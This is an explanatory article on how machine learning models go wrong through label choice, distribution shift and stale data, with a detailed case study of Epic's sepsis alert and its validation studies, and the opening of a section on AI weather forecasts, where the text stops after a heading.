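# Errors in AI results from training choices, distribution shift and outdated data

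## How training choices, mismatched data and old data produce wrong results

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most current AI systems work this way, from programs that read X-rays to the language models behind chatbots. Such a system can give wrong results even when its code has no faults. Its developers may have picked poor examples or set it to learn the wrong thing. Its users may apply it to cases unlike the ones it learned from, or the world may have changed since the data was collected.

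Learned components are awkward for safety engineers, who are used to checking a machine against its specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training data as the specification for such a component. An inspector can check a brake controller line by line against written requirements. For a pedestrian detector trained on a large collection of street pictures, the correct behavior is unspecified in any situation the pictures leave out.

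### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, every training example pairs an input, x, with an answer, y, called the label. In the pneumonia detector that Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use as an example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, x is a chest X-ray and y is whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. The training program runs a batch of inputs through the function, compares the outputs with the labels, and computes a penalty, called the loss, for how far off they were. It then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the loss smaller and repeats the process with the next batch. After enough rounds, the average loss on the training examples is low.

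Getting the training examples right proves little, since a model with enough adjustable numbers can simply store the answers. So developers set some labelled examples aside, train the model on the rest, and count its mistakes on the ones they set aside. If it gets 100 of 1,000 held-out examples wrong, ordinary sampling theory gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 12% for its true error rate.

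The "true error rate" here means the rate over all the cases that the same source would ever produce, in the same proportions, or in statistical terms, the error over the distribution from which the held-out cases came. A larger held-out set gives a more precise estimate of that rate, but it does not measure the error rate on cases from a different source. Similarly, adding 100,000 Ohioans to a poll of 1,000 Ohio voters would give a more precise estimate of opinion in Ohio, but it would not measure opinion in Texas.

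Developers often assume that training, test and operational data share one distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) discuss this "closed-world assumption" in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Some assumption about the data is unavoidable, as an extreme example in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows. Suppose a model tells cats from dogs, and overnight the two words swap meanings. The same pictures keep arriving in the same proportions, but every answer is now wrong, and nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone.

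### Three sources of error

Developers choose the label, the inputs, the sample and the objective that training minimises. Any of these choices can be bad even when the model scores very well on held-out data.

One training choice is which label the model learns to predict. The X-ray model learns to predict what physicians diagnosed, which is not quite the same as who had pneumonia. Where physicians tend to miss the disease, the X-ray is labeled "healthy", and training rewards the model for missing it too. The held-out examples have the same kind of label, so these misses count as correct answers in the test. Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, faced a similar choice with its alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because someone had to decide which past patients counted as having had it.

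A model can learn to rely on a clue that exists only in its training data. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars and, because real annotated pictures are expensive, added images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It is hard to rule out because developers have to anticipate a false clue to change the training data so that the clue no longer predicts the answer, and a good test score won't reveal the clues they missed.

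The same chapter describes a bad sample collected by a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had blood from patients but little from healthy men of the same age, so it asked university students to donate. A classifier could then separate the sick from the healthy almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without learning anything about the disease.

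Suppose that 0.1% of the people in the X-ray collection have pneumonia, the figure that Lipton and colleagues use. A model that always answers "no pneumonia" is right 99.9% of the time. If the objective counts all mistakes equally, training does little to move the model away from that answer. In *Drift Happens*, a study of how models age, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) met a milder form of the problem when they trained models to sort scientific papers by subject. They raised the penalty for missing a category in proportion to its rarity. In medicine or driving, the right penalty also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and no dataset contains that information.

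Errors also arise when operational data differs from training data, which can happen even when all of those choices were sensible. Hodge and colleagues list some ordinary causes: the fog is thicker than anyone planned for, a worn camera mounting blurs the pictures, one software module works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit, or somebody imports a car designed for American roads into Britain. Mismatch and training choices can overlap. The startup's student donors were a bad sample and would also have produced a mismatch on the first day with real patients. The two are still worth separating because different checks catch them. A careful reading of a label's definition can expose a bad label before training, while detecting a mismatch requires data from the place of use.

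Old data can cause two faults, which need different repairs. In the first, the inputs are accurate and current, but the model still relies on relations it learned from older data. Retraining on recent data usually fixes this. In the second, the model is sound but receives an outdated input, a record that was once right and no longer describes the world. For example, a route planner may choose the shortest way to the hospital over a bridge that closed last spring, because its map still shows the bridge as open. Retraining the planner would not fix this, and testing it would not reveal the fault, because its calculations are correct. The fault at issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, an outdated entry in a target database, is of this second kind.

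Even a low yearly error rate adds up if nobody reviews the records. Suppose a database starts with 1,000 correct records, and each year 1% of those still correct become wrong. After seven years, 1,000 × 0.99⁷, or about 932, are still correct and about 68 are wrong. The number of errors is slightly under 70 because the 1% applies only to records that are still correct. Somebody who then checks 20 records at random has about a one in four chance of finding no errors, and may well conclude that the database is fine. Real databases age less evenly, and errors may cluster, for instance in records for a district that has been rebuilding.

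### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. To say what kind of difference, it helps to write down the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of each input together with each answer. It splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

For email, P(x) is how often a message with a certain wording arrives, and P(y|x) is the chance that a message with that wording is spam. P(y) is the share of spam in all mail, and P(x|y) is how often that wording appears in spam and in ordinary mail. The products P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y) are equal. The types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

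In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, but the model had few dark images to learn from. A standard remedy weights each training example by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training, so that the few night images count for more. This doesn't work if the training set has no night images.

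In label shift, which medical writers often call prevalence shift, the frequency of each label, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x|y), stays the same. During a flu epidemic, for example, flu causes the same cough as it did in summer, but a much larger share of the people coughing have flu. Label shift fits cases where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, while covariate shift fits better where the input causes the label.

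In concept drift, P(y|x) changes because the correct answer for a given input changes over time. A photograph of an outfit that people labelled "fashionable" ten years ago may deserve the opposite label today. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), which calls this "concept shift", gives a more serious example. After 2020, a patchy haze on a chest X-ray that had once been labelled "bacterial pneumonia" might instead mean COVID-19. A model can also cause concept drift. If a lender's model finds that people in Oxford shoes repay their loans and people in sneakers default, and the lender acts on it, applicants will soon all wear Oxfords, and their shoes will no longer predict repayment.

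Label shift can be mistaken for concept drift because it usually changes P(y|x) too. In an epidemic, for example, a cough is more likely to mean flu. Under label shift, however, P(x|y) stays the same, so the illness has the same symptoms and only its frequency changes. Developers can often correct for label shift without new labels. According to Dive into Deep Learning, there is little alternative after abrupt concept drift to collecting new labels and retraining from scratch, though most real drift is slow enough that a few more rounds of training on recent data will do. The types also tend to occur together, as Holzinger and Colletti point out, and the terminology is not quite settled. Hodge and colleagues, for example, illustrate label shift with the arrival of an entirely new class, for which a trained model has no output.

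### The same test where the disease is rare

Label shift can ruin a model's usefulness even when the model itself works as well as before. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of people who have the disease, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of people who don't. Its positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct. In a specialist clinic where 20% of people have the disease, testing 1,000 people would produce about 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 69%. In a general screening programme where 2% have the disease, testing 1,000 people would produce about 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, which lowers the value to 16%.

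| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 / 260 = 69% | 18 / 116 ≈ 16% |

An alarm in the clinic is probably right, but in the screening programme five out of six alarms are false, and staff may start to ignore them. The test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, as Lipton and colleagues prove they must be under pure label shift. The model's output depends only on x, and people with the disease have the same distribution of x as before, so the test flags the same fraction of them.

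The proof also gives a hospital a way to estimate prevalence without diagnosing anyone. If p is the prevalence, the test flags a share of people equal to 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). A hospital where the test flags 11.6% of patients can solve for p and get 2%. Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of classes and turn it into a statistical test for label shift. Their method needs training examples of every class that turns up in use. It fails if the model flags sick and healthy people at the same rate, because the equation then has no unique solution. Most importantly, the method assumes that the change is label shift. If the model flags fewer people because a new scanner makes blurrier pictures, the same calculation will give a precise but wrong prevalence.

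### AUROC and calibration

Most models produce a score, and someone sets the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Researchers commonly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a model independently of any one threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

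The AUROC compares one positive case with one negative case, so it does not depend on prevalence. If ties count as half, the test in the table has an AUROC of 0.90 in both the clinic and the screening programme. A hospital cannot tell from this number alone whether most of its alarms will be false.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients a well-calibrated model gives a 30% risk of disease, about 30 in 100 have it. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities makes every risk estimate too low but doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on ranking.

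Label shift also breaks a model's calibration. If a model calibrated at 20% prevalence gives a patient a score of 50%, the patient's odds are 1 to 1, compared with starting odds of 20 to 80. At 2% prevalence, the starting odds are 2 to 98, about a twelfth as high, so the same score means a risk of about 7.5%. The correction is easy for anyone who knows both prevalences and can trust the original probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) presents a method that first calibrates the model on held-out data from the old setting, then adapts it to the new one.

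### What a score in one domain guarantees in another

Label shift is a friendly case, because so much stays fixed. For the general case there is a well-known bound, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for models that give yes-or-no answers. They call the setting of the training data the source domain, S, and the setting of use the target domain, T. For any model h from a chosen family of models,

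ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the model's error rate in the target domain and ε_S(h) its error rate in the source domain, which a held-out test estimates. The middle term measures how differently the two domains look to this family of models. Take any two models in the family, find how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs, and note the gap; ½ d(S, T) is the largest gap that any pair produces. The last term, λ, belongs to the best joint model, the single member of the family whose errors in the two domains have the smallest sum. λ is that sum. (With finite samples there is one more term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

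The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. On target data, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree. By the definition of the distance, this disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than the disagreement rate on source data. The disagreement rate on source data is at most the sum of the two models' error rates there. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

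Suppose the source error is 5%, half the distance is 6 percentage points, and λ is 4%. Then the error in the new domain is at most 15%. If λ were 50%, the bound would be 61%, which is too high to justify relying on the model.

A developer can measure the first two terms before deployment. Source error needs only source labels. The distance needs no labels because it depends on how much models disagree, not on whether they are correct. In practice, developers estimate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the domains are close. Measuring λ requires target labels, because one of its two parts is the error of h* in the target domain. Identifying h* also requires those labels. In *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015) therefore call the term "non-estimable"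 unless there are labelled data from both domains.

Users of the bound therefore tend to assume that λ is small. This assumption is reasonable for spam filtering, the recurring example of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, because people receive different mail but mostly agree on what spam is. It fails under severe concept drift, because no single model can fit both the old answers and the new ones.

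*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no algorithm can do without the assumption in general. Suppose the inputs are marks on a finely marked ruler. Source inputs lie on the odd marks and all have the answer "no", while target inputs lie on the even marks and all have the answer "yes". Each model in the family picks a cut-off and answers "yes" below it and "no" above. Covariate shift holds, since no mark has two answers. The marks interleave so finely that the distance between the domains is close to zero, and each domain on its own has a perfect cut-off. Yet a model that fits the source answers "no" nearly everywhere and is wrong on nearly every target case. The paper also gives pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where weighting the training examples greatly helps in one task and does great damage in the other.

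Real inputs seldom alternate at regular intervals, and the paper acknowledges that adapting models to new domains works in practice. The bound is also only an upper limit on error, so a model may do much better. But developers still need some labels from the new domain, because a low error on the old inputs and a resemblance between the old and new inputs are not enough to show that a model will work on the new ones. Those labels also make it possible to estimate λ, as work covered in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) shows.

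### Internal, external and temporal validation

Validation tests a finished model on labelled cases from outside its training set, and its value depends on where those cases come from. Internal validation uses held-out data from the same source as the training data, so it estimates only the ε_S(h) term of the bound. External validation uses data from another place or organisation. It directly measures error in that new domain only, so a model that passes at a second hospital may still fail at a third. Temporal validation uses later data from the same source, which makes it the type suited to an ageing model.

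The type of validation depends on how the data are split. If a hospital has ten years of records and holds out a random 30% for testing, it has done internal validation, because every year in the test set is also in the training set. To learn how the model will do next year, the hospital has to train it on the early years and test it on the late ones.

Holzinger and Colletti split a dataset into periods, train one model on all the data up to the end of each period, and test every model on every period. The scores form a grid, with internal validation along the diagonal and temporal validation on one side of it. One of their datasets holds 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which the models classify by sex. Hairstyles, clothing and accessories changed considerably over the century, and accuracy falls as the gap between the training and test periods widens.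 They also cite an earlier benchmark, Wild-Time, in which models that classify scientific papers lost roughly 20% of their performance on later papers, and methods designed to resist distribution shift did not recover much of that loss.

Their main result is that, across portraits, product reviews and scientific papers, the models that scored highest on data from their own period degraded fastest. These models had learned fine, local details that separate the classes very well in one period but tend to change first. Models that put a simple classifier on top of a large network, pretrained on broad data and then frozen, scored lower at the start but declined more slowly. A developer who picks the model with the best internal validation score may therefore be picking the one that will degrade fastest.

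## The Epic sepsis alert in American hospitals

In sepsis, an infection sets off uncontrolled inflammation and organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Antibiotics and fluids work best early, but the fever and racing pulse seen at that stage have many possible causes. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan physician, says in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be sure of sepsis afterwards but often not while it is developing.

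Epic's software already held the vital signs, test results and orders of millions of patients, so an automatic sepsis alert was an obvious addition. The company released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside Epic had properly checked how well it worked.

### Inputs, score and label

The first model is a penalised logistic regression, a simple technique by current standards. The program multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a total, z, and converts z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). During training, the penalty keeps the weights small so that the model relies less on chance patterns in the training data. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the company had studied hundreds of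 variables and kept 50. The 50 include lab results, vital signs, other illnesses, past hospital visits and medication orders.

The model gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 roughly every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

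Epic trained the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. As Singh describes it, Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. But billing practices differ between hospitals and between departments within a hospital, and clinicians also miss cases. The labels therefore reflected which patients the staff had recognised as septic, and when. The X-ray model that learns from physicians' diagnoses has the same weakness.

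A made-up case shows how such a model can do well in an evaluation and still be of little use. A patient arrives at noon with a fever. At 2 p.m. a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures, and at 3 p.m. she orders antibiotics. At 5 p.m. lab results show that the patient's kidneys are failing, which meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In the training data, patients on antibiotics had sepsis more often than other patients, so the antibiotic order raises the patient's risk score and sets off the alarm shortly after 3 p.m. A researcher who dates the onset to 5 p.m. will credit the model with almost two hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis more than an hour before the alarm.

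If another patient has the same infection but nobody suspects it, she has no orders for cultures or antibiotics, so her score stays low. If her bill never mentions sepsis, the developers' data list her as a patient without it, and the model's failure to raise an alarm counts as correct.

Kamran and colleagues use the term label leakage for inputs that already reflect a clinician's recognition of the disease. A billing code is a proxy label, a convenient stand-in for what the developers want to predict. In a well-known example from American medicine, a program that chose patients for extra help managing their care predicted future health costs as a proxy for health need. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, because the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness. Testing how well the program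 predicted costs would not have revealed this.

### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported the first independent test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They studied 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. None of Epic's training data came from Michigan, so this was an external validation.

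Wong and colleagues counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition there were 2,552 cases, or 7% of hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the range of 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's own documents.

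At Michigan Medicine's alarm threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33%, and its specificity was 83%. These figures count each hospitalisation once, although the score changes throughout the day. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that clinicians would have needed 109 evaluations per case if they had rechecked patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

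The alarm is most valuable for patients whom staff would otherwise treat too late. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics and 183 did not. About 60% of the 1,709 patients it missed also received timely antibiotics, so roughly 680 got neither an alarm nor prompt treatment. The model thus flagged about a fifth of the patients with sepsis who did not receive timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged.

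### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement to Jercich, quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the configuration "hypothetical" and said the threshold was low, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can. It said attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold. It also said the alarm might have spared the 183 patients a late diagnosis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* adds that Epic rejected the charge of secrecy on the grounds that administrators at its customers can see the full formula and all the inputs.

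The point about the threshold is correct, but the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could only have added to the 1,709 missed cases. TechTarget reports that in a later study in five hospitals, the model gave less timely warnings than older, simpler scores and missed more cases. This time, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said that the researchers' threshold was several points higher than most of its customers use, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. A lower threshold would do so, but the same trade-off means it would also produce more false alarms.

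Singh told the University of Michigan that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. He did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cull and colleagues defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83 for the same model. That matches the top of Epic's range and gives some support to Singh's explanation. The hospitals differed too, so the definition may not account for the whole gap.

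Still, some definitions of sepsis are better than others for judging an early warning. Hospitals buy an alarm to find sepsis that staff have not yet noticed, and researchers cannot tell whether it does so from a label that records only what staff noticed.

The best evidence in Epic's favour is a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. All 598 patients received standard care, and one group also had a sepsis flag in the record and a notification sent to a pharmacist. According to Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control, patients in the flagged group got antibiotics after an average of 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours for the others. A mediocre alarm may help when a pharmacist is ready to act on it. But the trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the model's predictions.

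### Predictions before the doctor's suspicion

Kamran and colleagues measured the leakage directly, again at Michigan Medicine, in 77,582 hospitalisations between October 2018 and December 2020. They took the model's highest score in each hospitalisation up to each of three cut-off times. The first was discharge, which favours the model because a patient may have had sepsis for days by then. The second was the moment when the patient met the sepsis criteria. The third and strictest was the earlier of that moment and the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

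| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row nearly reproduces the result of Wong and colleagues. In the last row, the model ranks patients slightly worse than chance. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalisations, so with a positive predictive value of 5%, an alarm this early was practically no help in predicting whether the patient would develop it.

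The gap between the rows is large because clinicians usually act before the formal criteria are met. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they had ordered at least one of the tests or treatments by then. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues stopped counting at the first blood culture, but only to 0.61 when they stopped at the first order for fluids. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects a bloodstream infection. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes the same problem in a small study of 226 emergency patients. Many alerts came well after the antibiotic orders, and several patients with sepsis never triggered an alert.

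An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, since a patient who has just arrived has few test results. Part of the drop to 0.47 may therefore be due to missing data rather than leakage. This makes little practical difference to a hospital, which needs the warning in those early hours.

### Why hospitals got different results

Michigan is one academic medical centre, and its patients may be unusually hard to classify. Lyons and colleagues tested the model at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022 and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The AUROC was lower in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

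A higher rate of sepsis should not by itself lower the AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence. The hospitals' patients must therefore have differed in other ways too. On a cancer ward, patients without sepsis may also have fevers, abnormal blood counts and antibiotic orders, which makes them hard to tell apart from patients with sepsis. With only nine hospitals, researchers can't say how much each factor contributed, especially since the factors tend to occur together. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, at about 12%, had the lowest AUROCs, but the AUROC at one hospital with 8.2% was almost as high as at one with 4%.

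*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 external validations of seven Epic tools, with more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. None of the tools with more than one study had a pooled AUROC above 0.79. For three of these tools (sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care), the range Epic reported was entirely above the pooled estimate. The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70).

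The pooled figure for sepsis comes from only three studies, the one by Lyons and colleagues at nine hospitals and the two Michigan studies, whose periods overlap. It excludes the favourable result of Cull and colleagues. The average is also a poor guide to how the model will perform at a particular hospital, because the model was close to useless at some sites and moderately good at others. Patel and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to run such a tool silently first, storing its scores without showing them to staff, and to compare those scores with patients' outcomes.

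Epic told the reporter Anuja Vaidya that most of the studies in the review concerned its first-generation models. For sepsis, all of them did.

### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, drawing on internal company documents, reported three changes that address the criticisms fairly closely. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of onset, relied less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The new model also replaces the old model's single weighted sum with many small decision trees, added one at a time during training so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

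*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version in four health systems, each of which had first tuned it on local records. The study followed 227,091 encounters after the new model went live. The old model kept calculating scores in the background, so the two could be compared on the same patients. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening of organ function. In the table, the threshold at each site is the score at which the model catches 60% of cases.

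| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The second row matters most, given what Kamran and colleagues had found. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new model's AUROC barely fell. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. The early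 data evidently contained enough information for a better model to use.

False alarms remain common, partly because sepsis is rare, as in the screening example earlier. Over a 12-hour horizon, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. Hospitals also still differ, and if Michigan copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row reflects another gap. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan met the criteria before a reliable score was available. The study excluded these patients, so its AUROCs leave out some of the most urgent cases.

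The rise in AUROC from 0.63 in 2021 to 0.82–0.92 in 2026 can't be credited to the new model alone, because the two studies covered different patients. The earlier study covered hospital admissions, while the later one included many people who went home from the emergency department after a few hours, and a model can easily rank such patients as low risk. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

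The label also still depends on what clinicians do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if they had a culture and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a case. An alarm could also help to make its own prediction correct by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that complete the definition. This effect was probably small at the four sites, because sepsis rates did not change after the new model went live and the new alarm replaced an existing one.

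Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions of sepsis on the same encounters. With Sepsis-3, there were 5,832 cases and the model's AUROC was 0.89; with the CDC's surveillance definition, 3,881 and 0.85; and with the definition the federal government uses to judge hospital quality, 2,366 and 0.94. The model's scores were the same each time. Most results held up when they tested predictions made before treatment, but the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The model may therefore still depend partly on the doctor's suspicion.

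*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), questions the usual way of scoring these models. Tuttle and colleagues tested the new version without local training in 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. This method ignores false alarms days before onset in patients with sepsis. It also favours the model because most patients without sepsis leave within hours and have little time to trigger an alarm. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

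They also simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute a later, correct one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. A hospital that follows their advice should test the model with muting applied, not just the model alone.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version by Epic's count, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. None of these studies measured whether the new version saves lives.

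### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Results for Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University, suggest that large differences between hospitals are not inevitable. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it at four sites in a community health system and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. This range is higher and narrower than the 0.82 to 0.92 for Epic's new version. Some of the consistency may come from the choice of sites, since the Epic study covered four separate health systems, including two large academic centres, where Epic's model did worst.

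The two models look more alike on false alarms. Valan and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.177 to 0.252 for Sepsis Watch, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.24 for Epic's new version under Sepsis-3. This measure is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. It depends on how common sepsis is, so the comparison is only rough, but it gives no reason to expect that Sepsis Watch would spare nurses most of the false alarms. A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis.

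Duke's developers also had to choose how to label patients. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, an earlier Duke study, describes a model trained on patients admitted through the hospital's emergency department in 2014 and 2015. The researchers left out anyone who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival. They labeled patients who developed it only after a transfer to intensive care as not having sepsis. This is reasonable for a model whose data end when a patient enters intensive care. But some of those patients may already have been getting sick on the ward, and training would then have taught the model to treat their early signs as harmless.

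## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes

A weather model has better labels than a sepsis model because its target, the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, does not depend on what any forecaster suspected. It also trains on decades of examples from the whole globe, but it has trouble with weather more extreme than anything in those decades.

### Physics-based and learned forecasts

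A physics-based forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. Forecasting centres produce it by data assimilation, which corrects a recent short-range forecast with readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. A supercomputer then solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, one small time step at a time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading system of this kind. Its most detailed single forecast is HRES. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points, whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

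A learned weather model uses a neural network instead of physical equations. It is usually trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF produced ERA5 by running one fixed version of its assimilation system over old observations, so that software upgrades would not look like changes in the weather.

*AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes ECMWF's own learned weather model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts its state six hours after the second. Training reduces the mean squared difference between the prediction and the recorded state. For a ten-day forecast, the program repeats this step 40 times, feeding each prediction back in as input. This takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor, while a physics-based forecast needs roughly a thousand ordinary processors.

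In tests on weather from 2022, AIFS's average errors were roughly 10% lower than those of the physics-based model through most of the lower atmosphere. At longer range, its forecasts for the northern hemisphere were on average as accurate as physics-based forecasts made more than 12 hours later.

### What makes a record new to the model

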